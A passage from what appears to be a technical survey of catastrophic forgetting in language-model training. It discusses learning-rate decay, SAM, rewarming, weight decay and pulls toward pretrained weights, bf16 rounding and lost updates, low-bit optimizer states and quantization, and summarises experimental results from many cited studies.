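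One experiment varied the length of the decay in WSD runs of the same size, always ending at 10 percent of the peak learning rate. Decaying over the last 20 percent of the run gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying over the last 5 percent, the shortest period tested, gave the best frontier. The settings that minimized pretraining loss were therefore not the best for retention in either experiment.

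These experiments also provide evidence on whether sharpness leads to forgetting. Adding random noise to the weights measures the average curvature over all directions, but fine-tuning moves the weights in one particular direction. Watts and colleagues measured the curvature along the actual fine-tuning change in the 60-million-weight models. It was lower after SAM than after AdamW, and it fell steadily as the peak learning rate rose. They attribute SAM's benefit to this lower curvature, not to fine-tuning moving the weights less.

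The curvature formula still predicts the amount of forgetting poorly. Watts and colleagues found that it usually overestimated the loss on the old data after fine-tuning on StarCoder, and that the overestimate was larger for models with more pretraining. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned small models to classify news, the formula instead greatly underestimated the loss, and they concluded that sharpness alone can't explain the sensitivity of longer-trained models. The formula is accurate only for small weight changes, and fine-tuning could have exceeded that range in both experiments. Low curvature at the starting point seems to reduce forgetting, but the shape of the loss farther away also matters.

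### SAM at 1 billion weights

SAM doubles the computation in each step, so Watts and colleagues tried using it only while the learning rate decays. In the 60-million-parameter model, the decay took up the last 10 percent of the run, so SAM added about 10 percent to the total computation instead of 100 percent. This kept much of the benefit of using SAM throughout.

They then applied the same idea to OLMo-2-1B, starting from a checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 50 billion tokens with a decaying learning rate, once with AdamW and once with SAM. The AdamW model averaged 43.2 on ten benchmarks and the SAM model 42.9. After fine-tuning both models, they compared how far each model's benchmark average fell below 43.2 at a matched fine-tuning loss. The SAM model's drop was 31 percent smaller after fine-tuning on MetaMath (math problems), 22 percent smaller after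 StackMathQA and 35 percent smaller after Tülu 3.

The result for the fourth dataset, MusicPile, is unclear. Watts and colleagues write in one passage that SAM made the model more robust on all four datasets, but in their conclusion they write that it did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. If the conclusion is right, SAM's benefit disappeared at this scale on one of the two datasets where it had been largest in the small models. They list only one random seed for the 50-billion-token runs, so it is hard to know how much the percentages would vary across seeds.

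### Why developers still decay the rate

Decay lowers the pretraining loss, mainly because it reduces the effect of noise. Each batch gives a slightly wrong gradient, so at a constant rate the weights keep bouncing around the bottom of the valley. For SGD with one weight and a loss of ½hw², gradient noise of variance s² keeps the average loss above its minimum by about

```
η s² / 4
```

when the step size is small. A tenfold cut in the rate therefore removes about nine tenths of this excess. AdamW changes the details but doesn't remove the noise.

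Yano and colleagues measured how much performance a model loses when pretraining skips learning-rate decay, and how much of that loss fine-tuning recovers. The table compares the constant rate with the best decaying schedule on each measure. In some runs they added mid-training, an extra stage on selected high-quality data, and kept the rate constant there too. They fine-tuned each model on Tülu 3 at many learning rates and used the best result.

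| Model and training | Extra loss before fine-tuning | Benchmark average before | Benchmark average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

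Without decay, the 8-billion-weight model in the second row gave correct tokens a typical probability about 12 percent lower. After fine-tuning, the models without decay scored higher in all six cases, by at most 1.4 points. Because these are final scores, on tests of instruction following, knowledge, truthfulness and other abilities, they reflect both new learning and retention and don't show how much each model forgot. Among the schedules for the 1-billion-weight model, sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71), but this is based on only seven schedules.

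A developer who releases a base model for use without further training has good reason to decay the learning rate, since skipping the decay would leave the model with a higher loss and users wouldn't benefit from reduced forgetting. The choice is harder for a model that will be heavily fine-tuned. In that case, using a short decay, or sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) during the decay, keeps most of the improvement in loss and reduces later forgetting.

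Stopping pretraining early means the model misses whatever it would have learned from the remaining data, and in the experiments of Springer and colleagues the base models kept improving until the end of pretraining. The best stopping point is also hard to know in advance because it depends on how later users fine-tune the model. A higher fine-tuning learning rate brings forward the point at which more pretraining starts to make the fine-tuned model worse. If the best fine-tuning rate falls quickly enough as pretraining gets longer, there may be no such point.

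### Rewarming for continued pretraining

After the learning rate has decayed, a developer who wants to continue pretraining on a large new corpus usually has to raise it again, because the model learns slowly at the low final rate. This increase, called rewarming, can raise the loss on old data even when the training data does not change. Ibrahim and colleagues continued training their model of 405 million weights on the Pile after it had finished a cosine schedule on the same dataset. Returning to the original peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ raised the loss by as much as 0.1, and going to twice that rate raised it by 0.2. A run that stayed at the low final rate had the same optimizer-state reset but showed no such rise.

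Switching to a newer English corpus raised the loss on the Pile by up to 0.35 and 0.45 at the same two peak rates, so rewarming seems to account for less than half of the early increase and the new data for the rest. After 300 billion tokens of the new corpus, the loss on the Pile had risen from 2.17 to 2.44, or to 2.23 with 5 percent replay. After 200 billion tokens of German, it was 3.56 without replay and 2.33 with 25 percent replay. In the model with about 10 billion weights, continued training on the English corpus raised the loss on the Pile from 1.75 to 1.98, or to 1.79 with 5 percent replay.

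Developers can avoid rewarming by saving a checkpoint from before the decay and continuing from there. They decay a copy of the model for release and keep training the original at a constant learning rate. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this on three successive portions of one corpus. The loss jumped briefly at each boundary because they reset the optimizer state, but the model forgot very little. They did not test the method on a change of corpus or language. DeepSeek's developers started from a pre-decay checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 and trained it on a further 6 trillion tokens, with 30 percent replay, to improve its coding. The model kept most of its general language ability.

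## Weight decay

The learning rate also affects the strength of weight decay. In PyTorch's AdamW, each weight loses a fraction ηλ of its size at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay setting. If the current data give a weight no consistent gradient, nothing replaces the loss, and after n steps the weight has shrunk to

```
size left = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−ηλn)
```

| Learning rate | Decay λ | Steps | Size left |
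|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 100,000 | 5% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 100,000 | 82% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 | 1,000 | 98% |

The first row resembles a pretraining run and the third a short fine-tuning run. Decay matters far more in pretraining because the learning rate is higher and the run is longer. Even with λ ten times larger, decay shrinks an unsupported weight by only 2 percent during the short run, and only if the number format can store such small changes.

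The table assumes a constant learning rate. Under a cosine schedule that ends at 10 percent of its peak, the average rate is 55 percent of the peak, so the weight in the first row would keep 19 percent of its size. Some recipes also exempt certain weights from decay, as OLMo-2 does with its embeddings.

Small updates from the gradient are enough to keep weight decay from shrinking a weight. With λ = 0.1 and learning rate η, decay moves a weight of 0.02 toward zero by 0.002η per step, while Adam can move it by about η. The weight holds its value if Adam's updates away from zero average 0.2 percent of its full step. Skills that keep recurring in a broad pretraining corpus are therefore fairly safe from decay.

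Weight decay shrinks past updates at the same rate as unsupported weights. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, use this to estimate how long a model remembers individual training texts. They trained an OLMo-7B checkpoint on benchmark questions four times, which raised its accuracy on them by 17 points. After another 25,000 steps of ordinary pretraining, 13 percent of that gain remained. With the settings in the first row of the table, decay alone would leave 47 percent of an update over the same period. Accuracy and update size aren't directly comparable, but Bordt and colleagues found that models generally forget texts faster than decay shrinks the updates, presumably because new updates also interfere with old ones.

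### A penalty in the loss works differently

Under Adam, a penalty of ½λw² in the loss acts very differently from AdamW's separate decay, because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient. The table shows the average pull toward zero on a weight of 0.02 with λ = 0.1. The noisy gradients in the last two rows average to zero.

| Gradient from the data | Pull per step, AdamW | Pull per step, penalty under Adam |
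|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002η | η |
| Noisy, typical size 0.01 | 0.002η | 0.2η |
| Noisy, typical size 1 | 0.002η | 0.002η |

With the penalty, Adam moves a weight that has received no gradient from the data toward zero by about the full learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the weight would lose most of its size in about 100 steps, whereas AdamW would take about 23,000 steps to halve it. Making the penalty a thousand times weaker would hardly help, because Adam would scale the smaller gradient back up. This could be a serious problem in fine-tuning, where weights that only the old data used may get little or no gradient. The two methods are also easy to confuse, because PyTorch's Adam and AdamW both have a `weight_decay` setting, which by default adds a penalty in Adam and applies separate decay in AdamW.

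A weight penalty can increase forgetting under SGD too. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested one on small networks that learned to reconstruct whole images and then trained on parts of them. Adding the penalty during the later training increased forgetting, probably because the network could shrink its weights with the least increase in training loss by reconstructing less accurately the parts of the image it no longer saw. A penalty during the initial training did not significantly reduce later forgetting.

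### Decay in pretraining and learning new tasks

A model trained with stronger weight decay may learn new tasks more easily. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) call this ability plasticity and measure it by a model's score on a new task after fine-tuning. They address retention of old abilities, a separate question, only in an appendix.

They pretrained Llama-2 models of 0.5, 1 and 4 billion weights and OLMo-2 models of 1.5 billion, varying only the weight decay within each group. They tried ten decay settings from 0 to 10 on the smaller Llama models, and between three and eleven settings from 0 to 1 on the others. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks: six sets of problems with written reasoning, five tests of language and common sense, and one set of safety examples. The table compares the decay that gave the lowest pretraining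 loss with the decay that gave the best average reasoning score after fine-tuning.

| Model | Pretraining tokens per weight | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1.5B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1.5B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In every group, the best weight decay after fine-tuning was above the usual 0.1. The two columns agree for the 4-billion-weight model, but it was tested at only three settings (0, 0.1 and 1.0), too few to detect a small difference.

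The two goals conflicted most clearly in the OLMo-2 models trained on 140 tokens per weight. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621, and raising it to 1.0 increased the loss to 2.706. The model with λ = 1.0 gave correct tokens a typical probability about 9 percent lower than the model with λ = 0.1 did. Yet both models with higher decay did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The model with λ = 0.1 came from an earlier project, so it may differ from the other two in more than its decay. However, some of the smaller Llama models also had a higher pretraining loss and a better score after fine-tuning.

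The advantage of higher pretraining decay didn't depend on one fine-tuning recipe. Han, Bordt and colleagues fine-tuned four of the OLMo-2 models on two reasoning datasets, using 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and fine-tuning decay for each. Models with higher pretraining decay still did better, both on average and when each model used its best combination.

The safety task also measured new learning. The models trained on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples, then answered 100 harmful prompts. Higher weight decay during pretraining helped them learn to give less harmful answers, but nobody fine-tuned them again to test whether they would keep doing so.

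The appendix measures retention as the change in average accuracy on five commonsense tests when a model learns the reasoning tasks. Models that learned the new tasks better also tended to have higher final scores on the old tests, but in some cases they had lost more relative to their own scores before fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't trace how forgetting changes with the amount learned, so it can't show whether higher decay reduces forgetting at equal new learning.

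The decay settings that were best after fine-tuning changed the base model's accuracy on the five tests by at most about a point, which roughly fits Han, Bordt and colleagues' conclusion that higher decay doesn't seem to affect the base model's abilities. The conclusion doesn't hold for λ = 1.0 in the OLMo-2 model with 140 tokens per weight, which scored 56 percent, compared with 61 percent for λ = 0.1.

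The paper suggests several reasons why decay might help, all based on correlations. When models were trained with higher decay, a simple classifier could identify a text's topic or sentiment more accurately from their activations. These models also had a smaller gap between their loss on training text and on unseen text, so they memorized less of the specific texts they had trained on. A model could therefore be better at learning new tasks partly because it retains less of its old data.

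### Decay during fine-tuning

Han and colleagues tested weight decay during further training in their study of output embeddings. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-410M on 40 million tokens of Korean at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, with the decay coefficient λ set to 0.1 or 0. Removing decay left forgetting essentially unchanged in Qwen, and the difference in Pythia was within the variation between runs.

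The Pythia results also show that a few runs can mislead. Han and colleagues measured how much forgetting they could prevent by raising Adam's ε on the output layer, with and without weight decay. After three runs, they had prevented 39.2 percent with decay and 29.0 percent without. After six, the order had reversed, with 32.7 percent prevented with decay and 38.4 percent without.

Weight decay should have a small effect here, since at these settings it shrinks a weight that gradients don't maintain by only about 1 percent per thousand steps. It also seems to matter little for new learning in fine-tuning. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* found that tuning weight decay had only a small, noisy effect on the loss.

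Decay can do more harm in a longer run, especially if other updates can't compensate for it. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. They added 32,000 tokens for Indian languages to the vocabulary of a model with about 32 billion weights, then trained only the new tokens' embedding rows. They tried to freeze the old rows by setting their gradients to zero, but AdamW kept applying decay to them. Over 8,000 steps, the old rows changed by about 4 percent. A decay of 0.1 with an average learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the peak they used, would produce a change of that size.

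Accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense test with four choices per question, was 79.0 percent in the original model and 71.5 percent after the new rows were in place. In the run with the decay error, it fell to 34.0 percent. Raj and colleagues attribute the drop to the shrinking rows, but the new rows were training at the same time. They also report that training new rows only on Indian-language text can disturb the model's English output even when the rest of the model is frozen, so decay may not explain the whole drop. They fixed the decay error by copying the old rows before each optimizer step and restoring them afterward.

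Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, tracked the effect of weight decay over up to 10 million steps. They pretrained a 12.6-million-weight transformer on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules. The model soon stopped using the other rules in its output, but it could still interpret them in its input for much longer.

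Without decay, the model eventually lost this ability as random differences between batches moved its weights. With strong decay, the model lost it sooner, after about 1/(ηλ) steps. At the learning rate Luo and colleagues used (η = 10⁻⁴), that is 100,000 steps if the decay coefficient λ is 0.1. Lowering the learning rate tenfold means decay takes ten times as many steps to erase the ability, but they found that random drift takes about a hundred times as many. In a very long run at a low learning rate, decay could therefore become the greater threat to unused abilities.

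Turning weight decay off is a reasonable precaution in fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (2026) recommends this for models that predict the forces between atoms, because decay pulls weights toward zero rather than toward their pretrained values.

### Decay toward the starting weights

An alternative is to pull the weights back toward their pretrained values w₀:

```
w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + ηλ(w₀ − w)
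```

A weight that the new data don't use then returns to its old value instead of shrinking to zero. Xuhong Li, Yves Grandvalet and Franck Davoine proposed such a penalty for image networks in 2018 and called it L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". The method needs no old data, but it requires a copy of the pretrained weights, which takes 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-weight model at 16-bit precision.

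By the earlier arithmetic, with λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the pull would undo only 0.2 percent of a weight's displacement in 1,000 steps, so a short run needs a much larger λ. Han and colleagues tested a range of values of λ on Korean text. The OLMo run included 1 percent replay. Each row compares runs with and without the pull at the same learning rate.

| Model | λ | Forgetting removed | Change in new learning |
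|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.1 | 0.5% | −0.1% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1 | 5.8% | −0.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 10 | 42.0% | −3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10 | 11.2% | −1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30 | 29.3% | −4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 | 64.3% | −15.4% |

An ordinary weight decay setting of 0.1 did almost nothing, and the values that prevented much forgetting also reduced new learning. Raising ε on the output layer removed 58.3 percent of the forgetting in OLMo and 69.5 percent in Qwen without reducing new learning. Lowering the learning rate is simpler, but Han and colleagues included only one lower rate in this comparison, 3 × 10⁻⁶. In Qwen, it prevented nearly all of the forgetting but also 53.8 percent of the new learning. A moderately lower rate might have done as well as the pull.

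Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) got better results in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*. They fine-tuned two models on 395,000 math problems, with and without a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. The old-test score below is the average of their results on common sense, general knowledge and coding.

| Model | Old tests before | Old tests, standard | Old tests, penalty | Math, standard | Math, penalty |
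|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.1 | 39.2 | 43.4 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.9 | 37.9 | 46.2 | 67.0 | 66.9 |

The penalty prevented about three quarters of the loss in both models and barely affected math. But Sanyal and colleagues ran it at half the learning rate of standard fine-tuning, and lower rates alone have greatly reduced forgetting in other experiments. The new task may also matter, since a mostly English model probably has to change its weights more to learn Korean than to get better at math. The penalty helped much less in ResNet-50, an image classifier, where accuracy on the original images fell from 79.0 percent to 36.9 percent with standard fine-tuning and to 44.8 percent with the penalty.

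The pull acts like a penalty of ½λ‖Δ‖², which is equally strong in every direction, regardless of curvature. The curvature formula therefore suggests that a pull strong enough to protect a weight with high curvature also holds back weights that could have moved with almost no harm to the old task. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method, instead estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and penalizes changes accordingly, but the estimate requires old data.

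A model that stays close to its pretrained weights can still lose old behavior. In Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment, a strong enough pull toward those weights preserved the model's ability to interpret the unused rules throughout the run. But the model stopped producing them as quickly as it did without the pull, because stopping required only a small change to the weights.

With LoRA, ordinary weight decay already pulls the model toward its pretrained weights, because it shrinks only the trained addition to them. If that addition reached zero, the model would be identical to the pretrained one.

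## Low-precision training and quantization

Weight decay and low learning rates change each weight by very small amounts, and some number formats can't store changes that small. Many training programs keep weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits, because it takes half the memory of the 32-bit format (fp32). Developers may also quantize the finished model, storing its weights in as few as 4 bits each, so that it needs less memory and runs faster.

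### How rounding erases an update

Near 0.02, the numbers that bf16 can represent are about 0.00012 apart. Suppose a weight is 0.02002 and each step should raise it by 0.00001. The sum, 0.02003, falls between two bf16 numbers and is rounded to the nearer one, 0.02002, so the update is lost. The same thing happens at every step, so after a thousand steps the weight is still 0.02002, when it should be about 0.03.

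Mixed-precision training solves this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, called master weights, in which small updates can accumulate. Near 0.02, fp32 numbers are about 0.000000002 apart. The program adds each update to the master copy and rounds the result to bf16 for the model's calculations. After six steps the master weight has risen by 0.00006, just short of halfway to the next bf16 number, and the rounded weight is still 0.02002. The seventh step takes the master weight past halfway, and the rounded weight jumps by 0.00012. It then jumps about every 12 steps. The master copy takes 4 bytes per weight, or 28 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights.

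The gaps between bf16 numbers grow with the size of the numbers, so large weights lose more updates than small ones. Rounding erases every update smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and some updates up to 1/256 (Singh, 2026, *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*). A step of 0.00001 can't change any weight larger than about 0.004.

Weight decay is an extreme case. When a program applies it as a separate step to bf16 weights without a master copy, as some programs in Singh's study do, it has no effect at ordinary learning rates because the shrinkage is lost to rounding. With λ = 0.1, the learning rate would have to be about 0.02 or more for the decay to have an effect.

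Stochastic rounding keeps small updates alive without a master copy. Instead of always choosing the nearest number, the program rounds up or down at random, with

```
probability of rounding up = (x − lower) / (upper − lower)
```

where x is the exact result and "lower" and "upper" are its two neighbors in the format. In the example, an update of 0.00001 has about an 8 percent chance of moving the weight by 0.00012, so on average the weight moves the right distance.

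Stochastic rounding adds noise. After 100 steps the weight should have moved by 0.001, but it typically moves by between 0.0007 and 0.0013. A weight whose updates alternate in sign should stay where it is, as it would under ordinary rounding, but stochastic rounding makes it drift by about 0.0003 over the same 100 steps. According to the curvature formula, this drift adds to forgetting wherever the old loss is steep. Error feedback avoids the randomness by storing the part of each update that rounding removed and adding it back at the next step, but this takes extra memory.

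### Robot-control models without master weights

Singh studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In 9 of 12 open-source repositories for fine-tuning these models, a default or documented recipe stores the trained weights in bf16 with no master copy. Four of the nine train whole weight matrices. The other five train LoRA matrices at learning rates high enough for full-sized updates to those matrices to survive rounding, and two of these five also train the part of the model that outputs the robot's actions.

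Singh fine-tuned two models on 454 demonstrations of simulated object-moving tasks and checked every 100 steps how many weights an update had left unchanged. In π0.5, a model with 4.1 billion weights, rounding erased between 96.7 and 99.7 percent of the updates to bf16 weights at the default learning rate. In SmolVLA, where about 100 million of the 450 million weights are trained, rounding erased 79 to 99 percent of updates at the default learning rate when all the trained weights were in bf16. With a master copy, at most 0.2 percent of SmolVLA's trained weights were left unchanged in any step.

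The table compares the documented bf16 recipes of LeRobot, a widely used robotics library, with the same runs using 32-bit weights. Each cell shows the share of tries that succeeded, averaged over three runs for SmolVLA and two for π0.5.

| Model | Learning rate | bf16 recipe | With 32-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10⁻⁴ (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | 10⁻⁵ | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
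| π0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1% | 80.9% |

Losing most updates did relatively little harm at the default learning rates but ruined the runs at a tenth of those rates. SmolVLA's gap at the default rate also depended on the test, shrinking from 10.2 to 4.2 points when the robot planned its movements more often. Training loss was a poor indicator of this harm. In the last row, it ended at 0.25 with the bf16 recipe and 0.19 with the copy.

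In these runs, Singh measured erased updates and success on the new task, but didn't test whether the models kept their earlier abilities. Singh also kept the learning rate the same across the comparison. Singh points out that bf16 storage acts like a lower learning rate, so a higher rate might recover much of the lost success.

A developer can lose updates to rounding without knowing it. LeRobot's guides describe the bf16 setting as mixed precision, although it keeps no master copy of the weights, and SmolVLA accepts a request for 32-bit weights but ignores it. The effect of the rounding is visible in released models. In 40 published SmolVLA fine-tunes, a median of 22 percent of the sampled weights were still bit-for-bit identical to the original model's.

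### Reinforcement learning with a delayed copy

Reinforcement learning programs for language models usually keep 32-bit master weights, which the optimizer updates, and use a separate bf16 copy to generate the answers they score. Rounding can keep small updates to the master from changing the copy. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of the copy's weights changed per step when they trained Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The master kept accumulating updates, but the copy lagged behind it by 50 to 150 steps.

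A test on 64 logic puzzles isolated the delay in bf16 training. A single optimizer step raised the accuracy of a 32-bit copy of the model from 17 to 84 percent, while the bf16 copy stayed at 19 percent through three steps.

The effect also occurs in larger models. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that each training step changed 0.6 or 0.7 percent of the bf16 weights in a 30-billion-weight model, depending on the kind of reinforcement learning, but more than 99 percent of the 32-bit weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main cause. In its experiments, rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable, and the stable rates were low enough for rounding to hide most updates.

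Gao and Gao replaced ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding or error feedback and computed the training loss on the same bf16 copy of the model that generated the answers. In 25 matched pairs of runs on models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, these changes raised scores by more than a point in 18, left them about the same in 6 and lowered them in 1, with an average gain of 6.1 points. The lower score came on a task in which the model had to work out rules for transforming lists. The delay caused by ordinary rounding had restrained sudden changes in behavior. Without it, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy leveled off at 52 percent, compared with 67 percent under ordinary rounding.

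The saved master weights can also behave very differently from the bf16 copy. At one checkpoint in a run on programming problems, the copy solved 59.8 percent of the test problems and the master solved 9.1 percent. Each master weight differs from its copy by at most half the gap between adjacent bf16 numbers. But the program uses the rounded copy both to generate answers and to compute gradients, so training never corrects how the model behaves at the unrounded values. When Gao and Gao converted a saved master to bf16, it scored 58.5 percent. When they converted the same weights to fp16, a 16-bit format with smaller gaps between numbers, the score was 16.5 percent.

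This study did not focus on retention and checked it only with GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Accuracy stayed at 83 percent after training on harder math, with either kind of rounding. GSM8K is so similar to the training task that this result is weak evidence about whether the model kept its other earlier abilities.

### When ordinary rounding did best

In *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy*, Shang (2026) continued pretraining Pythia-410M, storing the weight matrices in three ways. All runs began from the same weights, already rounded to an 8-bit format. Depending on the run, the program kept the 32-bit result of each update, rounded it to the nearest 8-bit number, or rounded it stochastically to an 8-bit number. The gaps between adjacent numbers in this 8-bit format are 16 times as wide as in bf16, and are about 0.002 near a weight of 0.02.

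The table gives the loss on held-out text, averaged over three training schedules. The loss started at 2.4337. Half of the 256-step runs kept Adam's stored moments from earlier training and half reset them.

| Weight storage | 256 steps, state kept | 256 steps, state reset | 512 steps, state kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2.4268 | 2.4269 | 2.4241 |
| 8-bit, nearest | 2.4215 | 2.4209 | 2.4200 |
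| 8-bit, stochastic | 2.4471 | 2.4484 | 2.4571 |

Nearest rounding gave the lowest loss every time, even though it left about 99.7 percent of the weights unchanged per step. Stochastic rounding made the model worse than it had been at the start. Resetting Adam's state didn't change the ranking of the rounding methods. It made the first step larger, as expected from the arithmetic of a reset, and about 3.2 percent of the weights changed in that step instead of 0.3 percent.

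One possible explanation is that a model late in pretraining has little left to learn, so most of its small updates are noise. Nearest rounding discards them, while stochastic rounding turns some of them into large random jumps. A model with more to learn needs its small updates. When Shang trained GPT-2-style models from random weights for 10,000 steps, stochastic rounding removed about 90 percent of the gap in loss between nearest rounding and 32-bit weights.

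A high count of lost updates is therefore not by itself evidence of harm. But Shang measured only loss on held-out text, with no separate new task and no test of particular old abilities, so the result doesn't show that rounding prevents forgetting.

### Whether lost updates protect old behavior

Rounding might protect old behavior, because an update that leaves a weight unchanged can't damage anything that depends on that weight. A pattern in reinforcement learning seems to support this. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared bf16 weights before and after whole training runs and found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of them unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning typically left only 0.6 to 18.8 percent unchanged. Reinforcement learning also tends to forget less.

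The idea that rounding protects against forgetting remains a hypothesis, and *RL's Razor* gives reasons to doubt it. In its experiments, forgetting consistently tracked the shift in the model's output probabilities, but not the share of unchanged weights or the size of the weight changes. According to Singh, the same paper traced the unchanged weights to bf16 training and reported identical performance with 32-bit training, though without giving numbers. If rounding were the main protection, switching to 32-bit training should have changed performance.

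Even if bf16 storage does reduce forgetting, a lower learning rate might do the same. A fair test would be to train a model with and without master weights at several learning rates and compare how much each version forgets for the same amount of learning. None of the three rounding studies did this. In an informal experiment that Singh cites, which format did better depended on the learning rate. When a language model with 187 million weights was fine-tuned on GSM8K, bf16 storage gave a lower held-out loss than a 32-bit copy at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but a higher one at 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵.

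Zhang, Ruia and colleagues (2025), in *When Less is More*, measured retention in Llama-3.1-8B while fine-tuning it with LoRA on language understanding, then math, then code. They stored the frozen original weights in 16, 8 or 4 bits but kept the trainable LoRA matrices in higher precision, so the study did not measure lost updates. Without replay, the 16-bit model's language score fell by about 30 points over the later stages, while the quantized models kept substantially more. The researchers suggest that rounding errors in the frozen weights discourage overfitting. However, they used one learning rate and one run per setting. The 16-bit model also solved only 20 percent of the code problems, compared with 40 percent for the 4-bit model, so its greater forgetting may just reflect a bad run.

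In another experiment, the learning rate mattered far more than the number format. *Max-Window Scale Estimation for Near-Lossless HiF8 W8A8 Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) continued training a 1-billion-weight model on web text, with and without simulated 8-bit rounding. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, both versions forgot roughly the same amount, and the version without rounding, which used bf16, scored 26.7 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent. Cutting the rate to 10⁻⁵ raised that version's score to 43.4 percent.

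Rounding after training can also undo new learning. Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, studied ternary models, which store each weight as −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. Fine-tuning adjusts a more precise value behind each weight, and the stored −1, 0 or 1 changes only when that value crosses a threshold. To release the model, the developer's software first rounds the precise values to bf16.

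Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon-E-1B-Base on GSM8K at a very low learning rate. This rounding then undid the change in 96.3 percent of the codes that had become nonzero. Accuracy fell from 58.8 percent to 0.8 percent when they required the answer format the model had learned. When they accepted the last number in each answer, accuracy fell only to 47.1 percent, 23 points above the original model, so much of what the model lost was the format. At the developer's recommended learning rate, 160 times higher, the rounding had no detectable effect on accuracy.

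In a different run, Sahai and colleagues trained another ternary model with its precise values stored only in bf16. None of its ternary codes changed, but its accuracy in the required format rose by 56 points, presumably through changes to the scales and the layers that aren't ternary. The number of unchanged weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed. They tested the new task but didn't measure how well the model retained older abilities.

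### Low-bit optimizer state

Storing each value of Adam's two moments in 4 bits instead of 32 also saves memory, cutting them from 56 to 7 gigabytes for a 7-billion-weight model, plus a little for scaling factors. Researchers introduced practical 8-bit versions in 2022 and 4-bit versions in 2023.

The main danger is that the second moment rounds to zero, because Adam divides by its square root. Suppose a weight has had a steady gradient of 10⁻⁵, so its second moment is 10⁻¹⁰, and the next batch gives a gradient of zero. With β₂ = 0.95, the weight should move by about 0.9 times the learning rate. If the stored second moment has rounded to zero, the denominator is only ε = 10⁻⁸, and the weight moves by 900 times the learning rate.

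Many 4-bit optimizers therefore leave zero out of the values they can store for the second moment. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* that the smallest remaining value is too large for many weights, including some in the output layer, so those weights take smaller steps than they should. They propose two corrections. One keeps zero but makes it very unlikely to be chosen when it would produce a huge step, and the other rescales the stored values. In pretraining runs on models of 130 million to 2.7 billion weights, both corrections narrowed the gap in loss between an existing 4-bit optimizer and 32-bit AdamW, by up to 70 percent.

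They didn't measure forgetting. But a minimum second moment works much like a larger ε, and Han and colleagues reduced forgetting by raising ε on the output layer. A 4-bit optimizer might therefore improve or worsen retention as a side effect, depending on how it handles values near zero.

### Quantizing a finished model

Simple quantization divides the weights into groups and rounds each weight to a multiple of a step s:

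```
quantized w = s · round(w / s)        s = (largest |w| in the group) / 2ᴺ⁻¹
```

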